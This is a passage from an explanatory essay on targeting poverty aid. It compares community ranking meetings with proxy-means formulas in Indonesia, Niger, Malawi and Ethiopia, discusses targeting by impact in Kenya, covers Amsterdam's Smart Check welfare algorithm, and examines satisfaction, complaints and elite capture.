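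Other adjustments suggest that residents were thinking about security. Neighbours ranked households with ties to local leaders 9 percentiles higher than their consumption implied, perhaps because such families can call on richer relatives in a bad year. Families that kept more of their savings in a bank also ranked higher. But households with any relatives in the subvillage ranked about 4 percentiles poorer in the private survey, which does not fit the security explanation and could reflect loyalty to kin. Neighbours also ranked households with a disabled or seriously ill member about 4 percentiles lower in the survey, but they made no clear adjustment for either at the meetings, perhaps because residents were reluctant to discuss a neighbour's illness in front of everyone.

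### Signs of prejudice

The researchers did not find that the meetings penalised minorities. At the same consumption, the meetings ranked ethnic minorities about 5 percentiles poorer than other households, which made them more likely to receive money. Religious minorities were ranked an estimated 2.5 percentiles richer, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4 poorer to 9 richer, which is too wide a range to rule out a penalty. Residents did not favour families that gave labour to village projects. They also did not punish families that spent heavily on tobacco and alcohol, and ranked them slightly poorer.

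Varying who attended made little difference either. The researchers randomly held half of the meetings during the day, when women could come more easily. As a result, the share of households represented by a woman rose about 10 percentage points, or roughly half, but the rankings did not change detectably. Nor did they change when only local leaders took part. Asking residents to start by naming the ten poorest households brought the final list somewhat closer to people's views of themselves, though only at the 10 percent significance level. Men and women, and leaders and ordinary residents, therefore seem to have shared the same standard. These results cannot rule out a prejudice that everyone held, so the direct estimates for minorities matter more.

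### The argument that the formula has the wrong target

Given these results, an advocate of community targeting can argue that a proxy-means test has the wrong objective, that residents correct this, and that a more accurate formula would only serve the wrong objective more efficiently. This is a stronger claim than that neighbours know useful facts, and each of its premises can be challenged.

The argument begins with the claim that a poverty programme exists to help people who are badly off, and that consumption per person is only a stand-in for how badly off they are. Many officials would accept this, but a finance ministry may have its own reasons to use consumption. It has to compare thousands of villages, which it cannot do with rankings made separately in each one. Taxpayers elsewhere also fund the programme, so they have some claim to a say in what poverty means.

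Next, the advocate has to show that residents' choices depart from consumption because residents have a different standard, not because they lack information. The Indonesian evidence supports this well for household size, moderately for widowhood and weakly for education. For any single household, nobody can say whether the meeting corrected the formula's goal or made a mistake.

The advocate must also claim that the residents' standard is good, or at least better than consumption. Much of it is easy to defend, since a family with no second earner and no rich relatives is at greater risk than its current spending shows. But widespread agreement does not make a standard just. Villagers elsewhere might agree that a lower caste needs less, or that a woman who left her husband deserves nothing, and the rankings from their meetings would match their private rankings as closely as they did in Indonesia.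 Evidence from three Indonesian provinces cannot show how often this happens.

Checking the list against people's views of their own lives is only a partial safeguard. People who have gone without for a long time may stop expecting more and place themselves higher on the ladder than an outsider would. That may be why widows did not rate themselves as especially poor, in which case their neighbours saw the hardship more clearly than they did. Or the widows may have been right about themselves, and their neighbours were relying on a stereotype. The data fit both explanations, so they don't show whose judgement to trust.

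Finally, the advocate must assume that residents' shared judgement should prevail where it conflicts with the government's measure. Alatas and colleagues more cautiously doubt that the case for overruling the community is strong enough, because the two procedures would have reduced poverty by similar amounts and residents were more satisfied with the meetings. They put the burden of proof on the government without claiming that residents are right. Their argument would also be weaker where the community's list harmed the poorest more, as it may have in Niger.

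In September 2025, Indonesian media reported that 45 percent of social assistance recipients might be the wrong people, and the government began to check 12 million recipients and removed 1.9 million. John McCarthy, in Devpolicy's *Who gets help and why* (2026), objects that officials treat such gaps as faults in the data when many of them come from how the system defines and measures poverty. In two case studies, the country's main cash programme reached only 44 and 23 percent of the households that a village ranking counted as poor. However, the same fieldwork found enumerators taking shortcuts and households hiding assets, so bad data must explain part of the gap. McCarthy is still right that a technical model can hide a political choice, because even with cleaner data, someone would have to choose between the official measure and the village ranking.

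### Helping the poorest or helping those who gain most

So far, everyone in the dispute has agreed that money should go to the worst off but disagreed about who they are. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) question that assumption in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*. If a payment does much more for some households than for others, a government that wants to do the most good may not want to pay the poorest first.

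In an experiment in western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Researchers studied 4,749 eligible households, in villages with and without payments. They predicted how much each household would consume per person without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. They based these predictions on 16 characteristics of the kind that proxy-means tests use, using a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. To avoid overstating their results, they predicted each household's outcomes with a model fitted to other households.

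They then compared the half of households predicted to consume the least and the half expected to gain the most from the payments. The first group consumed 45 percent less per person than the second, but the payments raised consumption 64 percent more in the second group than in the first. Household size best predicted both consumption and gains, since larger households were better off than smaller ones even without the money and also gained more from it.

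How to trade these two facts against each other depends on how much more a dollar counts for a poorer person. The researchers measured the value of consumption y per person as

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

so that an extra dollar is worth e^(−αy), and a larger α means a stronger preference for the poor. Take two invented households. One consumes $500 per person, and a payment would raise its total consumption by $250. The other consumes $900 per person and would gain $400. With α = 0, every dollar counts the same and the second household should get the money. With α = 0.001, a dollar for the second household is worth e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, of a dollar for the first. Its gain is then worth $268 in the poorer household's terms, which is still slightly more than $250. With α = 0.0075, a dollar is worth only 5 percent as much, its gain is worth $20, and the poorer household should get the money.

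*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) concludes that choosing recipients by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the preference for the poor, measured by α, is extreme. At α = 0.001, which is close to estimates of how people in a Nairobi laboratory weighed risks to themselves, a planner who could pay half the households would choose 54 percent of them from the most deprived half and 68 percent from the half that gains most. (Some households belong to both.) At α = 0.015, the shares are 96 and 29 percent. The 2022 working paper version gave 36 percent instead of 96, so the result depends on the details of the calculation as well as on α.

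The results also depend on which outcome is measured. On an index of food security, which covers things like skipped meals, the most deprived households gained about as much as the others. The follow-up lasted less than three years. Haushofer and colleagues also note that Premand and Schnitzer found no such trade-off in Niger, and they warn that paying those who gain most could deepen existing inequalities. In Kenya, widows and households with few working-age adults gained less from the money, perhaps because they had fewer opportunities to use it.

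This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a community's list shows what the formula *should* have aimed at. Neighbours in Indonesia gave widows higher priority for a payment and large households lower priority. A planner who wanted the largest gains in Kenya would have done the reverse in both cases. Both are reasonable departures from consumption per person, and perfect data on every household's consumption, and on what a payment would do for each household, would not settle which to follow.

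A community may also be trying to raise output when outsiders assume it is only trying to help the neediest. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, in *Decentralization and Efficiency of Subsidy Targeting*, studied traditional chiefs in Malawi whom the government had asked to give subsidised farm inputs and food to the needy. The chiefs showed some favouritism towards relatives, though it did little damage. They also tended to give farm inputs to households that would get higher returns from them, which made the allocation more productive than a proxy-means test could have. Some of those choices would look like errors if judged by need alone. But villagers commonly share with one another, so a chief might reasonably give the fertiliser to the best farmer and expect others to eat some of the harvest. The published version of the study (2020) found the pattern mainly in villages where people shared more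 than usual, which supports this explanation over simple misjudgement.

An article on VoxDev, a development economics site, discusses the same question for policies in general: whether a policy puts a household first because the household will benefit more or because its welfare counts for more. Answering that requires measuring how much each household gains, as well as knowing who the recipients are.

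### When an AI system departs from its metric

Developers of AI systems face the same ambiguity when they report an error rate. Suppose an engineer trains a model that reproduces the Indonesian meetings' rankings perfectly. The engineer tests it against consumption, where it scores 0.386 and the formula scores 0.451, and concludes that the model is worse. A colleague tests the same model against neighbours' private rankings, where it scores 0.752 and the formula scores 0.506, and concludes that the model is much better. More training data would not reconcile the two results, and training the model to predict consumption would probably raise the first score and lower the second.

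Developers can adapt the Indonesian checks to find out what causes such a gap. If the people who review a system's answers keep disagreeing with its metric, developers can give them facts they may have missed and see whether they change their minds. Developers can also compare different groups of reviewers, test whether the disagreements follow traits that should not matter, such as the dialect a user writes in, and ask the people affected by the results. If informed reviewers from different groups still disagree with the metric, and the people affected agree with them, the metric is probably leaving out something that matters. A deployed algorithm can do great harm when its developers miss this.

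The comparison with villages has a limit. Residents' disagreement with a formula deserves a hearing partly because the programme is meant to serve them, but a model's departure from its metric doesn't deserve one by itself. The departure might reproduce a judgement that people expressed in the training data and that the metric ignores, or it might be a malfunction. Developers need to trace it to people whose judgement they have reason to respect before they treat it as a correction. Until then, they can accurately say that the system departs from a particular metric. Calling the departure an error implies that the metric was the right goal, and the test provides no evidence for that.

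## Whether people accept the result

A government can pay people from a list without settling whose idea of poverty is right, but it needs people to tolerate the list. In 2008, Indonesia renewed a national programme that paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households. It chose the households by combining neighbourhood leaders' suggestions with a formula, and people protested over the resulting lists. According to Alatas and colleagues, some village leaders resigned rather than defend the choices to their neighbours, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. The researchers and the government's statistics bureau therefore designed the Indonesian experiment to measure acceptance as well as accuracy.

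### Acceptance and the right to decide

People use the word "legitimacy" in two senses. The first, perceived legitimacy, is how acceptable people find a procedure and its result, which researchers can measure. The second is whether someone has a justified claim to decide, which is a matter of argument and depends on reasons such as whether the people affected had a fair say and whether anyone will correct a mistake.

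Acceptance by the people affected is one kind of legitimacy, and a fair decision made by the right people is another. A procedure can have either without the other. A village may be content with a list of aid recipients that leaves out one despised family, especially if the family is too frightened to complain. A careful and fair procedure may still anger people who receive nothing. High satisfaction is useful to a government that wants to avoid complaints, but it does not show that the right people made the decision.

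Researchers have measured perceived legitimacy mainly by asking people how satisfied they are, counting complaints, asking which names people would add to or remove from the list of recipients, and recording whether officials had trouble handing out the money. People may give polite answers to a survey, and they complain more when complaining is easy. Proposed changes are more informative about the list because residents have to think about particular households.

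### Fewer complaints in Indonesia

Once each list was final, staff posted two copies in places such as mosques and roadside food stalls, next to a suggestion box and a stack of anonymous cards. On the cards, people could say whether they were satisfied with the list and whether it missed any poor households or included any that were not poor. At least three days later, facilitators collected the boxes and interviewed the subvillage heads. In Central Java, an independent company also surveyed three randomly chosen households in each subvillage.

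The figures for community targeting below add its estimated effect to the average in the subvillages that used the formula.

| Measure | Formula | Community targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 3.04 | 3.29 |
| Households a resident would add to the list | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| Households a resident would remove | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Subvillage heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% |
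| Complaints in the box | 1.69 | 0.61 |
| Complaints to the subvillage head | 4.34 | 1.66 |
| Facilitators who had trouble distributing the money | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| Money handed out at an open meeting | 58% | 66% |

Complaints in the box and complaints to the subvillage head each fell by just over 60 percent. The box received about the same total number of comments, including favourable ones, under both methods, so residents had not simply ignored it. The last row of the table is a sign of the heads' confidence, because a head who expected trouble could have the money delivered door to door instead.

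The heads' answers changed most but are the least reliable. A head has to face the neighbours after a bad list, and so has a personal reason to prefer a method that shares the blame. The researchers also tried to have each head interviewed by a facilitator who had not already visited that subvillage, but could not arrange this in North Sumatra. The independent household survey avoids this problem and shows a smaller gain of a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. Even under the formula, the average resident wanted to remove only about one of the roughly sixteen households on the list.

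### Why residents were more satisfied

Residents may have enjoyed taking part, preferred the names on the list, or liked knowing that their own community had decided. The experiment can test the first explanation. In a randomly chosen half of the community subvillages, facilitators invited everyone to the meeting. In the other half, the subvillage head chose at most seven people to attend, mostly local leaders. In the survey, 48 percent of households in the first group said they had attended, compared with about 18 percent in the second.

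Satisfaction was no higher where the meetings were open, although the gain should have been more than twice as large there if attending had made people more satisfied. This result was not obvious in advance, because Olken, one of the researchers, had reported in 2010 that direct participation can raise satisfaction. The attendance figures are slightly imprecise, since 11 percent of households in the formula subvillages also said they had attended a targeting meeting, presumably a different one. But the gap between 48 and 18 percent is large enough that attendance is unlikely to be the main explanation.

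It is harder to tell whether residents were more satisfied because they preferred the names on the community's list or because they knew the process was local. Alatas and colleagues found that satisfaction did not depend on how closely the community's list resembled the one a formula would have produced, and they infer that knowing about the local process seems to matter more than the names. This test is indirect, since a list can differ from the formula's because it reflects residents' opinions better or because residents ranked carelessly, and the effects on satisfaction could cancel out. Residents also proposed fewer changes to the community's lists than to the formula's, which suggests that they preferred the names.

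The later experiment with payments of almost $1,000 favours the process explanation. Sumarto and colleagues again found that households and village heads were more satisfied with community targeting, even though residents proposed about as many changes to its list as to the formula's. The two methods' lists probably had more names in common this time, because the community meetings started from a formula-generated list.

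In the first experiment's hybrid subvillages, residents ranked everyone at a meeting, but a formula made the final choice. Households there complained less than under the formula alone but were no more satisfied in the survey. Residents may have cared more about whether the community made the final decision than about taking part in the meeting.

### Why Niger was different

In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer surveyed households in 162 villages three to five months after payments began. About 89 percent of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied, and 83 percent wanted the programme to use the same approach again. Average satisfaction did not differ detectably between the committees and either formula.

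Whether a household was receiving money mattered far more. Recipients gave an average score of 3.7 out of 4, and other households gave 2.9. Among households that received nothing, 65 percent of those in committee villages wanted the same approach again. The share was about 7 points higher in villages that used the proxy-means test, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. It was 11 points higher in villages that used the formula for food shortages, and the evidence for that difference is much stronger. Nobody in the survey had experienced more than one method, so these figures compare how people in different villages judged their own village's method.

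Distrust of the committees is one likely reason. Of all respondents, 48 percent thought committee members might try to benefit themselves, and the way members ranked their own households gave this suspicion some basis. People who had this suspicion were more likely to say they did not want the committees back. The committees' small size cannot be the whole explanation, because only seven people decided in Indonesia's closed meetings and satisfaction there was just as high.

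The lists may also explain part of the contrast. In Indonesia, the meetings' lists matched neighbours' private opinions much more closely than the formula's lists did. In Niger, neighbours placed 62 percent of the households chosen by the committees among the poorest 43 percent, compared with 59 percent of those chosen by the proxy-means test, so the committees had almost no advantage by local standards. But the food-shortage formula did worst on this measure, at 52 percent, and it was the method that people who received nothing most wanted to see again. They must have been judging something other than how well the list matched local opinion. Some may have found it easier to be passed over by a formula than by neighbours whose motives they doubted, although the survey had no question about this.

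The two programmes also presented their formulas differently. In Niger, officials brought the list to the community for approval under all three methods, so there was a visible local step even when a formula produced the list. In the Indonesian formula subvillages, enumerators visited each house and a list later appeared on a wall. If people value knowing that a local process took place, Niger's approval step may have given its formulas some of the approval that only the meetings received in Indonesia.

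Differences in who answered the surveys do not explain the contrast. Half of the sample in Niger received payments, compared with about 30 percent of households in Indonesia, and recipients tend to approve of whatever method chose them. Giving more weight to non-recipients would therefore make Niger's committees look worse. The larger payments in Niger do not fully explain the contrast either, given the result of the $1,000 experiment in Indonesia. Premand and Schnitzer add that the two countries may differ in inequality and in how much villagers trust one another. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

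### Crime and social ties after a mistargeted programme

A list that people reject can do harm beyond the programme itself. Cameron and Shah (2014), in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?*, studied an Indonesian cash programme that sent much of its money to the wrong households. They found that this mistargeting increased crime within communities and reduced participation in community life. They call this decline in participation a loss of social capital, the trust and habits of cooperation that neighbours rely on.

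Places with worse lists may also have differed in other ways that affected crime, because nobody assigned the mistakes at random. The study also doesn't favour either route, because the programme combined community judgement with a proxy-means test. It suggests that the harm from a wrong payment can exceed the amount paid, at least where people live close together and know who received what. A comparison of formulas and meetings based only on consumption would miss this harm.

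### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A village meeting can replace a formula, but when a city builds an algorithm, residents usually have to react to a plan that officials have already made. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes one such case. Amsterdam caseworkers check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this first check. Officials knew the risks. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and resigned in 2021 over the resulting scandal, in which nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused.

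The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that shows how each fact changes the score.

Amsterdam then had to decide what would count as fair treatment. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first version wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 percent of Dutch applicants, which looks unfair to those without Dutch nationality. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33 percent of those without Dutch nationality and 40 percent of the Dutch, which looks unfair to the Dutch. The city chose to equalise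 the first pair of rates because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly.

City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, their advocates and other representatives. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. They still opposed the project and stopped working on it after six months. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

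Caseworkers were flagging about 7 percent of applications, or roughly 70 in every 1,000. If only 30 of those 1,000 were fraudulent, at least 40 of the 70 flagged applicants would have committed no fraud, even if the caseworkers caught every case. A better model could reduce needless investigations but would not answer the council's objection to scoring everyone to find so few. Some flagged applications do contain honest errors worth correcting, which is part of the city's case for checking them.

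The city went ahead, and its early tests confirmed that the first model was biased against migrants. The developers corrected this by changing how much weight each past case had in training. In further tests, the new version seemed fair by the city's measure and more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023, officials tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the old process, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be. The city ended the pilot that November.

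Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of people flagged. As Lighthouse Reports notes, more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so the cut-off was probably too low. The reversal in bias is harder to explain.

The result bears out the council's fear of discrimination, but it doesn't show that the council was right to prefer no algorithm. The city went back to caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. People can reject an algorithm without accepting the process it would replace. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the reporters that the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

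The deeper disagreement was about the objective, and no change to the 15 variables could have resolved it. The city asked the council how to detect incorrect applications fairly. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should instead deal with benefits that lagged behind living costs and with the distrust that recipients faced. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

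### Testing whether involvement helps an algorithm

Amsterdam's experience cannot show whether consultation made Smart Check more or less acceptable, because no similar city built the same model without consulting anyone. A fair test would keep the algorithm and its decisions the same and vary only who helped to set its aims. Otherwise, people might approve of a participatory system because it made better decisions.

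Researchers would also have to question people who did not take part. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients and 15 council members, so almost everyone the model affected would only have heard about the council. In the village experiments, Indonesian residents who stayed at home were apparently content to know that local people had decided, but in Niger many people knew who was on the committees and were suspicious of them. An algorithm designed with a citizens' panel could get either reaction, depending on whether people trust the panel.

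### Manufactured acceptance and what complaints reveal

If residents are just as satisfied when seven invited people decide as when the whole subvillage is welcome, as in the Indonesian study, an official who only wants a quiet village can skip the open meeting. Worse, an official might hold a meeting for show and gain residents' approval without giving up any power. The hybrid subvillages are somewhat reassuring, because residents there seemed to notice that someone else had the final say. But the facilitators had openly announced the government's check, which a less honest official would not do.

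In Niger, the communities approved more than 99 percent of the households on the lists that officials presented to them. Premand and Schnitzer warn that this may not mean they agreed, because field staff reported that villagers tended to avoid disagreeing with a list once someone had presented it. The later survey supports this warning, since many respondents said the programme had missed poor households or included richer ones.

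Official accounts of Smart Check show how consultation can be mistaken for consent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) states that the council "provided valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The city did change the model in response, but a reader would not guess that the council had asked the city to stop. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff, a claim the pilot did not support. AI companies invite the same suspicion when they report how many people took part in a consultation but not what those people opposed.

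Defenders of satisfaction data can reply that complaints help identify errors as well as measure mood. If a resident writes that the list missed a poor widow, the government can check her case. Devpolicy reports waves of protests after Indonesia's mass removal of aid recipients in 2025, especially from people who believed they were victims of system errors or unfounded accusations. Some were probably right, but a government that treated the protests only as a public relations problem would not find out which ones.

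The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors. In Niger, non-recipients in villages that used the proxy-means test were 12 percentage points more likely to say that the programme had included a household that was not poor than those in villages that used committees. Yet the test had included fewer such households, measured by consumption. The Indonesian meetings drew far fewer complaints than the formula, even though they misclassified slightly more households by the same standard. In both countries, complaints seem to have reflected residents' own idea of who was poor, or what they happened to know, more than the government's measure.

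Some complaints are caused by a limited budget. Niger's programme had enough money for only about half of the poor households in its villages. Residents who reported that it had missed a poor household were usually right, but changing the selection method would not have helped.

Complaints also miss errors that no single person can see. A woman whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could have protested that her application was in order, but she could not have known that it was more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city discovered this only by comparing outcomes for whole groups.

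## Whether the powerful take over the process

Complaints also fail as a check when people fear those they would have to accuse. Elite capture happens when leaders or well-connected people bend a participatory process to their own benefit. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) note in *Does Elite Capture Matter?* that central governments often use a formula instead of local knowledge because they fear elite capture.

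Powerful people can give benefits to those they favour, or they can influence the criteria for who qualifies. A village head might put a cousin on the aid list, or landowners might persuade a meeting that day labourers are lazy and don't count as poor. Researchers can detect favouritism by checking whether leaders' relatives receive more than equally poor neighbours. Influence over the criteria is harder to detect, because the meeting may apply its standard honestly to everyone, and the landowners' relatives gain no more than other people like them. Most field studies have looked for favouritism.

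### Why capture might be worse locally

In the *Federalist Papers* of 1787, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay made an early version of the argument that powerful interests capture small governments more easily than large ones. In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, Bardhan and Mookherjee tested the logic of this argument with a model of elections.

In their model, some voters follow policy and vote partly according to what each party would do for them. Campaign spending sways the rest. Some of the rich pay for a lobby, which funds parties in return for policies that suit the rich. A party that wants to win then behaves as if it were adding up everyone's welfare with unequal welfare weights. Each poor person's weight is the share of poor people who follow policy. Each rich person's weight is

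a + ℓ × χ × G

where a is the share of rich people who follow policy, ℓ is the share who pay for the lobby, χ is how well campaign money wins votes, and G is the party's chance of winning. Suppose that 40 percent of the poor and 90 percent of the rich follow policy, half the rich pay for the lobby, χ is 0.5, and the party has an even chance of winning. A rich person's weight is then 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.03, and a poor person's is 0.4. The party cares about two and a half times as much about the rich person. If everybody followed policy, money would win no votes and all the weights would equal 1.

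Some features of local politics make capture worse in this model. A few rich families in one district can organise more easily than the rich of a whole country, and voters may know less about local policy because the media cover it less. Other differences from national politics reduce local capture. When a local election is hard to predict, the lobby has less reason to pay the leading party. National parties can also move their money to wherever it wins the most votes, so the lobby's money is worth more to them than to local parties. Under realistic assumptions, Bardhan and Mookherjee found that decentralisation increases capture in very unequal districts and reduces it in more equal ones. They concluded that the overall effect was ambiguous and that researchers would have to measure it case by case.

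People can have unequal influence over a village meeting even without campaign spending. Those who understand the procedure, attend and support one another are likely to have more influence than those who stay at home.

### Open and closed meetings

The first Indonesian experiment tested directly for capture by comparing open meetings with closed ones, which only a few invited people attended. Leaders who wanted to distort the list had their best chance at the closed meetings, but Alatas and colleagues found that error rates in the two types of meeting differed by only 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

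The same result could have appeared if leaders had also controlled the open meetings, but this is unlikely because facilitators reported that a few people dominated the discussion in only 15 percent of meetings. Households that included a leader or a leader's relative were also about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money when a meeting drew up the list than when the formula did. Closed meetings may have reduced this gap to about 3 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Even when leaders met without the rest of the village, their families were no more likely to receive money than under the formula.

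A $3 payment gave leaders little to gain, so Alatas and colleagues repeated the test in the later experiment with payments of almost $1,000. In a randomly chosen half of the villages that held meetings, the head invited only five to eight leaders. About 15 percent of households attended these closed meetings, compared with 59 percent at the open ones.

This time, the researchers separated formal leaders, who held government posts, from informal ones such as teachers and religious leaders. They also examined three existing national programmes. The last two columns of the table show how much more or less likely leaders' families were to benefit than other households with the same consumption.

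| Programme | Households receiving it | Formal leaders' families | Informal leaders' families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, formula | 11% | −3.4 points | −3.3 points |
| Experiment, meetings | 14% | −4.2 points | −2.0 points |
| Cash payments in 2008 | 39% | +4.7 points | −6.6 points |
| Free health insurance | 42% | +8.2 points | −6.4 points |
| Subsidised rice | 75% | +3.2 points | −6.1 points |

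Neither formal nor informal leaders captured benefits in the experiment, and formal leaders' families fared no better under closed meetings than under open ones. In the existing programmes, formal leaders' families did have an advantage, while informal leaders' families received less than expected given their consumption.

Alatas and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how many households a programme covers. A village official's family can pass for moderately poor when 40 percent of households receive help, but not when only the poorest tenth do. The advantage was smallest for subsidised rice, perhaps because three quarters of households received it anyway.

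Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in the working-paper version of *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, also looked at when the favouritism happened. They found no sign of it in the government's survey-based list of poor households. It appeared later, when local officials adjusted the lists and handed out the benefits, and it was most common in villages that had received many places relative to their poverty. A formula that produces a list free of favouritism therefore does not protect a programme if local officials control who finally receives the benefits.

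Elections did not seem to reduce favouritism by formal leaders, which was, if anything, more common where villagers elected their head than where the government appointed one. Elections were not assigned at random, so villages with elected heads may have differed in other ways from those with appointed heads. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that voters will stop capture on their own.

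### How much capture costs

Even the largest advantage in the table, 8 points for health insurance, may do little damage to the programme as a whole. Imagine 1,000 households, of which 150 belong to formal leaders or their relatives. The programme insures 420 households. An 8-point advantage brings in 12 extra leaders' families, who make up 2.9 percent of those insured. Leaders' families consume about 9 percent more than others, so capture raises the average consumption of insured households by

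0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 percent. The loss is small because there are few leaders' families, they gain only a few extra places, and they are not much richer than their neighbours.

The 9 percent figure may understate the gap, because it compares leaders' families with all other households, and the families who lose their places are probably poorer than average. If the gap between leaders' families and the families they displace were 50 percent, capture would raise recipients' average consumption by about 1.4 percent. That is still a modest loss for the programme, though it is serious for the 12 families who go without insurance.

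Alatas and colleagues also made a fuller calculation that gives more weight to poorer people, using the same welfare formula as Hanna and Olken with ρ set to 3. On their scale, 0 means no programme and 100 means the benefits go to the households with the lowest consumption.

| Programme | As it was | Without capture by formal leaders | With a well-run proxy-means test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 26.4 | 26.2 | 41.4 |
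| Cash payments in 2008 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 77.3 |
| Free health insurance | 61.8 | 62.9 | 78.4 |
| Subsidised rice | 88.3 | 88.7 | 94.9 |

On average, ending capture would add about half a point, and a well-run test would add almost 14 points. The researchers conclude that governments could gain more than 20 times as much from better targeting as from ending capture. In the experiment's formula villages, they found that most of the gain came from more accurate data on households the government already surveyed, and less from surveying households that village officials had left out.

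The comparison probably makes the formula look better than it is, because this simulated test, like the one for the national programme, relies on cleaner data than governments usually have. But even a tenth of the estimated gain would be more than twice the gain from ending capture.

More seriously, the calculation covers only favouritism in who receives benefits. As the researchers acknowledge, it leaves out money that leaders steal before anyone receives it. It also leaves out the resentment that a few well-known favourites can cause in a village. And because it assumes that consumption is the right standard, it cannot measure the harm from leaders who distort the criteria.

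### Niger's three committees

Members of some of Niger's selection committees favoured their own households. Premand and Schnitzer compared members' households with others that were similar in consumption, food security, assets and their neighbours' opinions of them. Members' households were 20.4 percentage points more likely than similar households to qualify for payments in the ranking by the mixed committee of ordinary residents, and 14 points more likely in the ranking by the leaders' committee. The committee of women who were not leaders showed no significant favouritism. The largest bias came from ordinary residents, which suggests that having a say over one's own household contributes to favouritism at least as much as being powerful does.

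Averaging the three committees' rankings reduced the committee members' advantage. Suppose the 40 poorest households will receive money and a member's household belongs in 60th place. If the member's own committee ranks it 20th and the other two rank it 60th, its average rank is about 47th, so it receives nothing. In the combined list, the members' advantage fell to 8.2 points, which is significant only at the 10 percent level.

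Committee members gained no detectable advantage for their relatives, and their favouritism did not significantly worsen the list as a whole. One reason is that members typically made up only about 12 percent of a village's households. The formula was another safeguard, because officials had used it to remove roughly the richest 7 percent of households before the committees began. Averaging would have worked less well if members of different committees had agreed to help one another, so it depended on the committees' independence as well as their number.

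### Chiefs in Malawi

Malawi's chiefs had far more freedom to favour their own families. Almost all had inherited the position, and only one of those Basurto and colleagues interviewed had ever faced suspension. The government did not strictly define who was needy or check the chiefs' choices. Chiefs' relatives, who made up 27 percent of the sample, were 6 percentage points more likely than similar households to receive subsidised farm inputs and 12 points more likely to receive food aid.

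This was clear nepotism, but it diverted little aid from the poor, because chiefs' relatives were no richer than other villagers. The relatives had slightly less education and spent slightly less on food other than staples. The third number in the Indonesian calculation, the gap in consumption between insiders and others, was therefore zero or negative.

The chiefs were still less accurate than a simulated proxy-means test. In 2012, they gave farm inputs to the wrong households in 14.4 percent of cases, compared with 10.9 percent for the test. For food aid, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. But the chiefs used information that the formula lacked. Families that had recently suffered a drought or flood were 8 percentage points more likely to receive food aid, and chiefs tended to send farm inputs where they would raise harvests most. A government that removed the chiefs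 to stop nepotism would also lose this knowledge.

The study may understate capture by the rich, since its sample left out households with bank accounts, about 15 percent of the population. If chiefs gave fertiliser to wealthy allies, many of those allies would not appear in the data.

### What Ethiopian leaders kept

Abay, Berhane and colleagues (2024), in *Targeting Social Assistance in Fragile Settings*, gave community leaders a chance to keep money for themselves. In each of 180 Ethiopian villages, six leaders divided a budget among 20 households. They could first keep up to 10 percent for "administrative costs", although the task required little beyond their time and each had already been promised $4 or $5 for it. The researchers randomly varied the size of the budget, whether the money was real, and whether leaders had to follow five set criteria or could write their own.

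| Conditions | Share of budget kept | Groups that kept the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria, imaginary $360 | 6% | 45% |
| Set criteria, real $180 | 8% | 81% |
| Set criteria, real $360 | 10% | 93% |
| Own criteria, real $360 | 9% | 84% |

Leaders became greedier when the money was real, and somewhat greedier when there was more of it. Some may have felt that they had earned a share, since choosing recipients takes time and can bring complaints. But they were usually better off than the people who would otherwise have received the money.

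Leaders also favoured people they knew, mainly when they had the larger real budget and had to follow the set criteria. In those villages, households that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of ties to the leaders were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to receive money. Favouritism was weaker where leaders wrote their own criteria, which is surprising because governments usually impose rules to prevent it. Abay and colleagues suggest that leaders can use rules as a pretext when nobody checks whether they followed them.

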